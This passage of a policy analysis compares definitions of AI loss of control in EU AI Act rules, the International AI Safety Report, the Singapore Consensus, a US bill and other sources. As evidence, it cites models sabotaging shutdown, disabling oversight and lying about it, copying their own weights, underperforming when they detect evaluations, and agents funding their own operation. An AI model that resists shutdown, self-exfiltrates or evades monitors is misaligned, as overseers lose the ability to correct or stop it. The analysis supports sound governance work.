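The first draft of the code, published in November 2024, listed six risks: earlier versions of the present four, large-scale discrimination, and the automated use of models for AI research. COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) gave this taxonomy its own section. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had only four risks on its compulsory list, and discrimination was among the risks that providers only had to consider. METR's *Safety and Security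 Framework*, an example company policy based mainly on that draft, lists the same four.

Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that a voluntary code could not make part of a legal definition optional, since Article 3(65) names fundamental rights alongside public security. The words "specific to" offer a reasonable defence of the shorter list. Simple software can discriminate on a large scale, and other EU laws forbid such discrimination, whereas only very capable models are likely to escape their developers' control. But manipulation does not fit this defence well, because cheap models can also flood a network with persuasive messages.

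The final text is a compromise. A signatory must consider risks to fundamental rights when it compiles its list, but it decides whether any of them is systemic. Automated AI research no longer has its own entry and is instead listed among the sources of loss of control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions threats to fundamental rights directly after the four compulsory risks, without indicating that they rank lower.

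### Tiers that the provider sets

Once a signatory has identified its risks, it decides how much of each is acceptable. It defines "systemic risk tiers" by what a model can do. These must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model has already reached. For loss of control, a provider might define one tier as the ability to copy itself to an outside server in a test, and another as the ability to do so without detection by the company's monitors. The signatory describes the safeguards each tier would require and explains why they would keep the risk acceptable. For risks outside the compulsory four, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

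The signatory must leave a safety margin. Samwald and colleagues want it to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, capabilities that improve after the assessment, and circumvented safeguards. They define deception to include a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, so a low score on a loss-of-control test is not by itself reassuring. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must take measures, such as withholding or recalling the model, before it proceeds.

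So far this resembles the Seoul commitments and shares their main weakness. The Code prescribes no number of deaths for any tier, and it allows a provider to express its estimate of a risk as "moderate" if the provider considers that adequate. Two providers with equally dangerous models could set different tiers and both follow the Code.

Under the EU rules, a regulator sees the provider's reasoning. The provider gives the AI Office its full framework within five business days of approving it. It also submits a model report that justifies the decision to proceed, states what would undermine that justification and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the framework, the provider must estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. Providers usually update the report at least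 every six months for their most capable models.

The AI Office doesn't approve a model before release. The provider's report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the Office can let a provider acting in good faith deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim report without delay. The Office might therefore not see the complete case for a model's safety until three weeks after the public began using it.

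### Reporting serious incidents

The Act requires providers of covered models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories of the Code accept fixed deadlines, which run from the day they become aware that their model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
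| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply if the provider suspects such a link "with reasonable likelihood". This matters most for infrastructure, because hardly anyone can be certain two days after a blackout that the damage is irreversible. The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the provider's response. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

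This table has no row for loss of control. The closest is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of its developer's systems. A provider would face no reporting deadline if its model resisted shutdown inside a data centre for a week and harmed nobody. If the model caused a death, the provider would have ten days to report it, the same as for a death caused by bad medical advice.

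Even the five-day deadline is open to dispute. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over competing readings, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not include cybersecurity breaches among its harms. A provider whose model had copied itself to a rented server and done nothing else could argue that no serious incident had occurred. The AI Office would answer that the Code expressly names self-exfiltration and that signatories should read it with its purpose in mind. That seems the better reading, but one more line in the definition could have prevented the dispute.

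If a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the signatory must reassess its framework, and it may also have to update the model report "within a reasonable amount of time". The AI Office could learn from the updated report about an escape that staff caught in time, but weeks later and as part of a long technical document.

### Who owns what

The Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so a court or parliament would hold the Commission to account. The mandate also includes many duties for providers and many powers that the Commission can choose whether to use.

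| Body | Must | May |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a covered model | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Argue that its model poses no systemic risk |
| Commission, through the AI Office | Publish a list of covered models; reject unproven arguments; answer national referrals about AI systems | Designate models; demand information; evaluate models; require mitigation; fine providers |
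| Scientific panel | Give facts and reasons for any alert | Send a qualified alert |
| National authorities | Enforce the rules for AI systems outside the Commission's remit | Refer suspected breaches to the AI Office |

The Code uses "ownership" in a narrower sense within a company. It recommends making executives who run research or products responsible for managing the systemic risks those activities create, including the response to serious incidents. Another executive, who must not run such activities, monitors this work. The executives responsible for the risks have the power to change a product, but they also have the most to lose from delaying it.

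The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the division of supervision between the Commission and the member states. It confirms that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. It also gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for many AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise several kinds of system, including those used as safety components of critical infrastructure. If a developer used its own general-purpose model to build an assistant for running a power grid, and the grid's operators could no longer stop the assistant, the Commission would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the assistant.

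A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises can refer the case to the Office. The Office then has up to four months to say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. This is one of the few duties with a deadline that the rules place on the Commission, and a complainant can check whether the Commission has met it. The procedure would be too slow to help in an emergency. The Office can act sooner on its own initiative, but the amendments don't require it to lead the response when people lose control of a model.

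For the systems it supervises, the Office can now inspect premises, seal records, make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalties. Its powers over models come from other articles and took effect on 2 August 2026. They include access to models for evaluation, orders to mitigate risk, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, which include the largest developers. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

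The Commission's announcement of 3 August, one day into enforcement, describes a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers and a scientific panel of 60 experts that had recently held its first meeting. It names no company under investigation. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission had already opened a formal investigation into X in January under another law, the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images linked to the company's Grok tool appeared on the platform.

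Staffing may limit the AI Office more than its legal powers do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 2026 amendments require "adequate resources" for the Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so those who set the budget still decide how much it gets.

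### Whether an open category can support a mandate

Critics can fairly object that the Act builds uncertainty into law. Legislators did not know which dangers advanced models would bring, so they based a category on whatever the most advanced models can do and left others to fill in its content. Providers estimate the risks, a voluntary code lists four of them, and the Commission adjusts the thresholds. Each step looks like ordinary risk management, with scores and tiers, but loss of control has no accident record to give such scores a firm basis. A company could therefore follow every step and still have only a well-documented guess about the risk. The arrangement also favours the companies, since they hold most of the evidence and make the first estimate.

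The reply is that a regulator can work with an open category if the law names the regulator and lets it ask questions. Product safety law has long relied on words like "unsafe", which officials and courts have interpreted case by case. A closed list written in 2024 would have missed some risks, and the EU would have needed new legislation to add each one. Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model that nobody anticipated as posing systemic risk, demand the provider's reasoning, and reject that reasoning.

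The reply is convincing about supervision, since a regulator can demand a risk assessment without knowing exactly where systemic risk begins, but it is less convincing about blame. If the Commission did not act on a dangerous model, it could say that the risk had not seemed "significant" or "reasonably foreseeable", and that it was allowed but not required to intervene. The rules make the Commission responsible for supervising the models, but the open definition of systemic risk makes it hard to prove that the Commission failed.

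The EU's clearest definition of loss of control is still in a code of practice that providers are free not to sign, and the 2026 amendments made this part of the problem more lasting. They removed the Commission's power to approve a code by an implementing act, a type of binding EU measure, and they state that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

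### The seven questions

1. What kind of event? Article 3(65) covers a risk that a model poses. Actual events matter under the incident rules, which sort them by the harm done and have no class for loss of control.
2. Caused by what? Any cause will do. Recital 110 mentions misuse, unreliability and autonomy, and the Code's definition of loss of control doesn't depend on why people lost the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.
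3. How severe? The impact must be "significant", with no figure. A serious incident needs only one death.
4. How reversible? Article 3(65) sets no condition, and the Code treats difficulty of reversal as a contributing feature.
5. Before harm or after it? Mostly before. The duty to notify can begin as soon as a provider knows that its training run will pass 10^25 operations, while incident reporting begins once the provider knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.
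6. Who decides? The Commission decides which models stay in the category. The provider decides first whether a risk is acceptable, and the Commission can challenge the answer. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.
7. Who takes the rest? The Commission can bring in a general-purpose model below the threshold by designating it, which works as a partial residual clause. National authorities take most other AI systems. A dangerous narrow model that is not yet part of any system has no owner under these rules.

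## Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus define loss of control more narrowly than the EU's Code of Practice. They require both that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model and that they have no clear way to regain control, while the Code requires only the first. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering paper, quotes the Code's definition and the Report's one after the other as the views of AI safety practitioners, but a model that ignored its off switch for an hour would meet only the Code's definition if people still had a clear way to regain control.

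### Two versions of one definition

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI ends up "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The second edition, published in February 2026, keeps this wording in its summary and glossary, but its chapter on loss of control (section 2.2.2) instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

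The two versions can give different answers. Suppose an agent has copied itself to ten known data centres, and engineers can remove it by closing all ten for a week at a cost of billions. This is loss of control only under the chapter's version, because there is a clear path to regaining control. If instead an agent escapes at night, nobody knows how to stop it, and an engineer finds a cheap fix in the morning, then only the glossary's version applies during the night. An owner could use the glossary's version in an emergency because it depends on what people know at the time. The chapter's version requires an estimate of the cost, and it doesn't specify how much is "extremely costly" or whose costs count.

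Researchers already use different versions of the Report's definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a May paper on emergency response, adopts the chapter's wording and bases its classification on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a June paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes the older wording and credits it to the 2025 edition. A law that used "the Report's definition" would have to cite the edition and page.

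Because of the word "anyone's", the definition doesn't cover a stolen model that obeys the thieves, even though its developer has lost control of it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) instead say loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which would include the stolen model.

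The definition of "control" has also changed. The 2025 edition defined it as the ability to exercise oversight over a system and to adjust or halt it. The 2026 glossary drops oversight and defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. Operators who can switch off a trading system but cannot follow what it is doing may therefore have control under the 2026 definition, though they would lack it under the 2025 one.

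### Severity

Both versions define loss of control by how hard control is to regain, and neither sets a minimum amount of harm. In the 2025 edition, Bengio noted that the consequences would not necessarily be catastrophic, giving the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. AI could also cause a catastrophe while people still control it, for example through malicious use. Loss of control and catastrophic risk therefore overlap only partly, so a mandate to address one does not necessarily cover the other.

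The 2026 chapter concentrates on "particularly severe scenarios" and separates them from current cases of AI producing unwanted output. Some experts consider outcomes as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity plausible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* takes the definition to cover only scenarios with catastrophic or existential risk, which suits its purpose, but the wording contains no such limit. A harmless program that copied itself everywhere and that nobody could remove would meet the definition. A drafter who wants to cover only catastrophes has to add a minimum level of severity.

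Other writers use a much lower threshold for loss of control. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called the term "poorly defined to date", and the paper counts a chatbot that circumvents a guardrail as technically a loss-of-control event. That fits poorly with the definition the same paper quotes, since the chatbot's operator can normally switch it off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) starts from people's ability to set and achieve goals, and concludes that AI far below superintelligence can already take some control away from individuals and groups. This may be a good account of control in general, but an emergency agency that adopted it would be responding to incidents constantly.

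### Three conditions, and why experts disagree

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity to do so.

The 2026 edition lists seven relevant capabilities, including deception, evading oversight, persuasion and autonomous replication. The 2025 edition listed ten, including offensive cyber capabilities and the ability to develop other AI systems. Neither list works as a threshold, because experts don't agree on which combination of capabilities, or what level of each, would be enough for loss of control. Laboratory studies have produced simple examples of some of these capabilities. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about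 it. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own weights.

Propensity is harder to observe. A system might undermine control because somebody instructs it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a video game coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned the wrong goal, but its performance in training had not shown this.

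There is also a mathematical argument for expecting loss of control. An overseer could interfere with almost any goal, so a capable system that pursues a goal will usually do better if it escapes oversight. In the 2025 edition, Bengio objected that some key mathematical models behind this argument wrongly assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely. These models also assume that an AI system has "goals", which researchers cannot directly observe in general-purpose AI.

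The deployment environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. The 2025 edition had two main factors, capabilities and their use, and treated deployment as background. Making deployment a third condition affects who is responsible, because a developer can test what a model is able to do, but a power company decides whether the model may operate switches on the grid. A mandate that covers only developers leaves no one responsible for the deployment environment.

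Experts disagree about all three. Some consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. No single test result could settle the disagreement, since a sceptic can accept that a model can deceive people and still trust the monitoring. Bengio and colleagues also find it difficult to determine when a model is likely enough to undermine control "to warrant mandatory mitigation". Even if governments agreed on thresholds, an owner might not know when a model had crossed one, because capabilities might interact in poorly understood ways.

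### Malfunction or systemic risk

The Report sorts risks into three groups. In the 2026 edition, malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form and act on their own beliefs and goals.

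The EU's Code instead classifies loss of control as a systemic risk, but the EU and the Report define that term more differently than the Report's footnote suggests. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of advanced models. The Report's glossary reserves the term for risks from changes in behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities", so the link to capabilities that the Act requires comes close to disqualifying a risk under the Report's definition.

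| Case | EU rules | Report, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can shut down an advanced model | Systemic risk, on the Code's compulsory list | Malfunction |
| A model helps someone make a chemical weapon | Systemic risk, on the Code's compulsory list | Malicious use |
| AI causes widespread job losses | Doubtful, since the risk must be specific to the most advanced models | Systemic risk |
| People stop checking the advice AI gives them | Doubtful, for the same reason | Systemic risk |

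A parliament might set up an agency to deal with "systemic AI risk" without defining the term. Under the EU's definition, the agency would hire AI engineers and weapons specialists. Under the Report's definition, it would hire economists and psychologists, and if a model escaped from a laboratory, the agency's director could correctly say that this was a malfunction and so outside the agency's remit.

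The Report's group also changed between editions. In 2025 it had six headings, including privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition kept only one of the six, the labour market, because it concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. If an agency's mandate had followed the latest edition, the agency would have lost responsibility for privacy and copyright in February without any decision by legislators.

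Loss of control does not fit entirely under malfunctions either. The 2026 chapter covers active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. A footnote distinguishes this from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. For similar scenarios, it refers readers to the section on human autonomy, which belongs to the systemic group. The chapter also discusses people who deliberately direct an AI system to undermine control. Such a system does what its user intended, so it has not malfunctioned by the glossary's definition. Someone assigned responsibility for malfunctions might therefore be responsible for only part of loss of control.

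### Four routes in the Singapore Consensus

The Consensus defines loss of control in nearly the same way as the Report's glossary. In the first edition (May 2025), Singapore AISI described scenarios in which advanced AI ends up "outside of human control", again with no clear path to regaining it. Casper and Mindermann kept this wording in July 2026, except that they deleted the reference to artificial general intelligence.

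The Consensus differs from the Report in two small ways that could matter in a legal text. It uses "human control" where the Report uses "anyone's control", and the first is narrower if one AI system oversees another, as now happens inside AI companies. If only the overseeing AI could stop a model, the model would be outside human control, and lawyers could argue over whether an AI counts as "anyone". The Consensus glossary also defines control as an activity, monitoring a system and intervening where needed, whereas the Report's glossary defines it as an ability. Under the Consensus definition, an agent that nobody is watching is outside control even if its owner could stop it with one command.

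The 2025 edition names two routes to loss of control, and the 2026 edition adds two more. The four routes fit the shared definition to different degrees.

*AI systems actively undermine people's control.* A model might disable its monitors and copy itself to servers that nobody can find. The definition fits this case best because people want to stop the system and don't know how.

*People passively cede control.* The 2025 Report gives several reasons this could happen: AI decisions may be too fast or opaque to check, people may trust them too much, and competitors may delegate more to AI. A bank that leaves its lending to AI has a clear path back, because it can still switch the system off, but doing so may be ruinous if it has dismissed its loan officers. "Extremely costly" therefore covers this route better than "no clear path" does, although the Report uses "extremely costly" in a chapter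 about active loss of control.

*People deliberately release highly autonomous agents.* Casper and Mindermann point to projects such as Conway and Moltbook, where agents have shown a high degree of autonomy and even earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Whether such an agent is outside human control depends on who else can stop it. If it rents a server, the hosting company can close the account, so the definition of loss of control does not apply until the agent can move to new servers faster than companies can shut it out. The release might be the last time one identifiable person could prevent the loss of control, so an owner of this risk would want power over the release itself.

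*AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.* People might be able to shut down every individual system and still be unable to change the overall direction. The definition concerns systems that operate outside anyone's control, and no individual system here has to do that. The definition fits this case only if "systems" can mean the whole AI economy, which would be a strange reading in a statute.

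So the definition describes an outcome that the first three routes can lead to, and the fourth needs its own definition. A single body responsible for all four would also need very different powers. An AI safety regulator could test for active undermining and a banking supervisor could limit how much lending a bank delegates, but neither could do much about the gradual spread of influence through society.

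### The age of the evidence

The 2026 International AI Safety Report finds early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but at levels too low to cause it. Agents still lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for copies of themselves. This assessment is less reassuring than the 2025 edition's, which described existing systems as "not capable of undermining human control". It is also now a year old, because the report used evidence published before December 2025.

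Casper and Mindermann repeated the judgement in July 2026, but the sentence appears word for word in their May 2025 edition and both editions cite the Report for it, so the repetition adds little. Their newer material is more worrying. They describe credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace", and they say that behaviour that undermines control now makes safety testing difficult in practice. They also caution that experiments on replication and resistance to shutdown are evidence about single capabilities and do not show that current systems can cause full loss of control.

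The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues is more recent but covers older models, assessing 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. Three of the authors independently rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered that property fully, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory, settling differences by majority vote. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", by which they meant a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

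Some of the grades conflict with the Report. Uuk and colleagues rate situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible" because the evidence is, on balance, against it. The study with the strongest methods found evidence against it, and the two studies that found evidence for it could not separate self-knowledge from memorised facts. In the Report, Bengio and colleagues found that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. The two groups may disagree partly because their evidence comes from models of different ages and partly because they define awareness differently. If a duty began when a model "has situational awareness", people would dispute from the start whether the duty applied.

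The February judgement predates the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 and Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. AI development was one of the ten capabilities on the Report's 2025 list. These events don't establish that AI systems can now escape everyone's control for good, but a minister who cites the February judgement today is citing an assessment of last year's models.

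### Limits that the writers set themselves

A drafter cannot present the Report's definition as one that governments have agreed. The Report makes no policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Over 30 countries and international organisations helped to nominate its panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback. The same caution applies to the Consensus, because the contributors from the EU AI Office and the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes took part as individuals.

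Casper and Mindermann call for "clear, operationalizable red lines" on loss of control, but the section they refer readers to, on assessing that risk, proposes none. This is understandable, because they leave AI policy research out of scope and a red line is partly political. Scientists can work out how to measure whether a model copies itself to an outside server, but whether to forbid running such a model, and who must stop anyone who does, are policy decisions. The gap is at least a year old, since the 2025 edition already listed technical red lines as a topic for future research.

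The 2026 Consensus comes closest to assigning responsibility in a companion report on AI agents. The report sets out ten principles, including interruptibility and human oversight, and finds that responsibility for managing the risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and the open-source community. No single actor can make an agent safe, because one company may train the model, another give it tools and a third run it on its servers. This is also a good reason to name one institution that must act when the others don't, since each company can otherwise claim that another is responsible.

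### The seven questions

1. What kind of event? Both texts define a state of affairs in which people no longer control AI systems. A worrying test result or a brief escape is a warning sign. The Consensus also includes slow social change, which has no single moment at which an owner could begin work.
2. Caused by what? Neither definition requires a particular cause. The Report nevertheless files loss of control under malfunctions, while the Consensus covers accidents and deliberate acts, involving one system or many.
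3. How severe? There is no severity floor in either text.
4. How reversible? This is the central test. There must be no clear path to regaining control or, in the Report's chapter, regaining it must be extremely costly or impossible.
5. Before harm or after it? The definitions can apply before anyone is hurt, but only once control has gone. That is too late for a duty to prevent the loss, and neither text creates a duty of any kind.
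6. Who decides? Nobody has this task. Somebody would have to judge whether a path is "clear" or a cost "extreme", possibly within hours.
7. Who takes the rest? The Report has other groups for other risks, but no institution owns any of them. The Consensus describes shared responsibility for agents and has no residual clause.

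## Deciding where loss of control begins

The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus place the start of loss of control later than the EU's Code of Practice does, and other writers disagree with all three. *Signals in the Noise* recounts that early work on AI safety treated control as either kept or lost, while newer work treats its loss as a matter of degree. An owner still needs a threshold to determine whether its duty applies at a given time, because the duty can't partly apply.

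### Three contrasting definitions

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sets the lowest bar. It lists seven conditions, and any one of them makes a "loss-of-control scenario". A system meets the first six if it:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators established
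- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals that its designers or operators did not intend
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms

The seventh condition, the only one that mentions harm, covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". A company's lawyer could argue that "otherwise" makes the first six examples of harmful behaviour, but that reading is less natural because each condition has its own lettered line and the word "or" joins them. On the more natural reading, the first six don't require harm, so a spreadsheet assistant that adds up the wrong column has produced a loss-of-control scenario.

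The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme within 90 days of enactment to test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely each one is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss-of-control scenarios. The department would report the results to the developers, recommend containment and contingency plans, and send Congress a proposal for permanent federal oversight within 360 days. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for. Those that refused could not deploy their systems and would pay at least $1 million a day. Those that complied could deploy their systems regardless of the test results.

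A loose definition does limited damage in a mandate like this, because a wrongly counted event wastes some analysts' time but does not block any product. It would still distort the statistics. Every model disobeys an instruction sooner or later, so if the definition counted every disobeyed instruction, the likelihood of a loss-of-control scenario would be close to 100% for every model, and Congress could not use the figure to tell a dangerous model from one that just makes mistakes.

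RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to restrain a general-purpose AI that acts autonomously, "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". This excludes the spreadsheet assistant. However, "leading to" suggests that something has already happened, while "potentially" suggests that the catastrophe may still lie ahead, and an official responding to an incident would have to decide which reading applies. The word "unintended" is also a problem, because someone who releases an agent to cause chaos intends the consequences.

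In 2025, scientists and people from AI companies signed a statement at a Shanghai meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose systems coming "to operate outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks". The first half is nearly the Report's wording, but the second half replaces the Report's test of whether control can be recovered with a test of how severe the risk is. A system that nobody controls would therefore count even if engineers knew how to recapture it within days, provided it was dangerous enough in the meantime. The statement doesn't require any actual damage. Because it joins "catastrophic" and "existential" with "and", a literal reading leaves out a disaster that could kill a million people but could not end civilisation. The signatories presumably didn't mean to exclude such a disaster,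 and a statute should say "or" so that it is covered.

### The choices behind the wording

These definitions disagree on five points, and a drafter has to settle each of them.

RAND's definition concerns oversight, while the Shanghai statement concerns control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* helps separate the two by describing control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Oversight is mostly the sensing part. Operators may still be able to shut down a system after their monitoring fails, or may be unable to stop a system they can monitor well. A duty that begins when oversight fails will usually begin earlier than one that begins when control fails. The earlier start suits a body that investigates, but it suits a body that shuts systems down much less well, because the right response to failed monitoring is often to repair it.

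A definition may also count a single failure as loss of control, or it may require a lasting inability to control the system. The nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether AI models would let a sandboxed computer shut down in the middle of a task. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and some models did so even when told to allow the shutdown. Each of those 79 runs satisfies the sixth condition of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The model still remained under human control in all of them, because the researchers had built the sandbox and could end the experiment by other means. Under a definition that requires lasting inability, the trials are therefore evidence about a risk but not instances of loss of control.

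Recovery is hard to pin down because it depends on the responders as well as on the system. Suppose the same agent escapes control at two companies. One has clean backups and a practised team, and removes it within hours. The other has neither and must rebuild its network over several months. Under a definition based on recovery, only the second case counts as loss of control. That makes sense for an emergency service, which should go where people cannot cope alone, but a body that tracks the behaviour of models would want to record both cases. The system's behaviour also affects recovery. Uuk and colleagues include both power-seeking systems that resist correction and merely unpredictable ones in their definition, but concentrate on the former because they are much harder to recover from.

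Some writers apply the term "loss of control" only to AI that is more intelligent than people, while others, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, require only a "sufficiently capable machine". Neither definition helps an owner much, because nobody can measure during an incident whether a system is superintelligent, and a fairly simple program could do enormous damage if a utility had put it in charge of the power grid. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by considering where people use a system, what resources it can reach and what it is authorised to do. In one of its examples, an assistant that manages an inbox doesn't need permission to delete emails because it can archive them, so its owner should withhold that permission. An inspector can check such facts in a system's settings without deciding how intelligent the system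 is.

The last choice is whether loss of control must cause damage to count. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* reports a view on which loss of control is itself a harm, alongside deaths and financial losses. A mandate that adopted this view would cover a model as soon as it escaped, even if it then did nothing. Requiring damage keeps the caseload small, but it also excludes near misses, which an owner can learn from before any damage occurs.

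| Definition | What people lose | Must the loss last? | Capability required | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Obedience to instructions, rules or intended scope | No | None | Only in the last of seven conditions |
| EU Code of Practice | Ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | None in the definition | None in the definition |
| RAND | Adequate oversight | Not specified | Autonomous and general-purpose | Potentially catastrophic consequences |
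| Shanghai statement | Anyone's control | Not specified | General-purpose | Catastrophic and existential risk |
| International AI Safety Report (glossary) | Anyone's control | No clear path to regaining it | General-purpose | None |

### How Apollo Research put a price on loss of control

Stix and her colleagues at Apollo Research looked for the boundary in the literature. They collected the disasters that researchers describe and asked how bad each would be, rather than proposing another definition.

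The researchers reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They counted a passage as a scenario only if it explained in some detail, as a story or an argument, how an AI system could bring about an outcome. Most of the works never used the term "loss of control", so the researchers kept any scenario that could reasonably fall under the definition in the EU Code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the International AI Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus. Of the 40 scenarios that met this test, they discarded those whose outcomes were too vague for them to estimate a monetary cost, which left 12.

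Stix and colleagues wanted to place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity reflects how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence reflects how hard it is to stop the event once it has started, not how hard it is to repair the damage. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes halfway. They used economic cost as a stand-in for both.

The researchers used suitable existing estimates for half the scenarios and made rough calculations for the rest. In one scenario, AI systems that manage the power grid cause long blackouts and lock out their operators. The researchers assumed that 5 to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the United States would go unmet for three months, and valued each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000. The low case is 82 million megawatt-hours at $10,000 each, or about $0.8 trillion. The high case is 246 million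 at $15,000 each, or about $3.7 trillion. The average of the two is $2.26 trillion.

Because the costs vary so widely, the researchers converted them to a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The scale scores a cost of $1 as 0 and a cost of $550 trillion, roughly its figure for human extinction, as 100. Every tenfold increase in cost adds just under seven points.

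| Outcome | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and steals billions from financial systems | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email tool makes people more anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| Grid-management systems cause long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Military AI sets off a conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A security system locks administrators out of hospitals and ports | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
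| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI system's help | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People shut down automated production that the economy depends on | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The study divides the scale into three categories. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* covers events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain. *Strict loss of control* covers permanent events of maximum severity, such as extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and the other four are strict. Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control.

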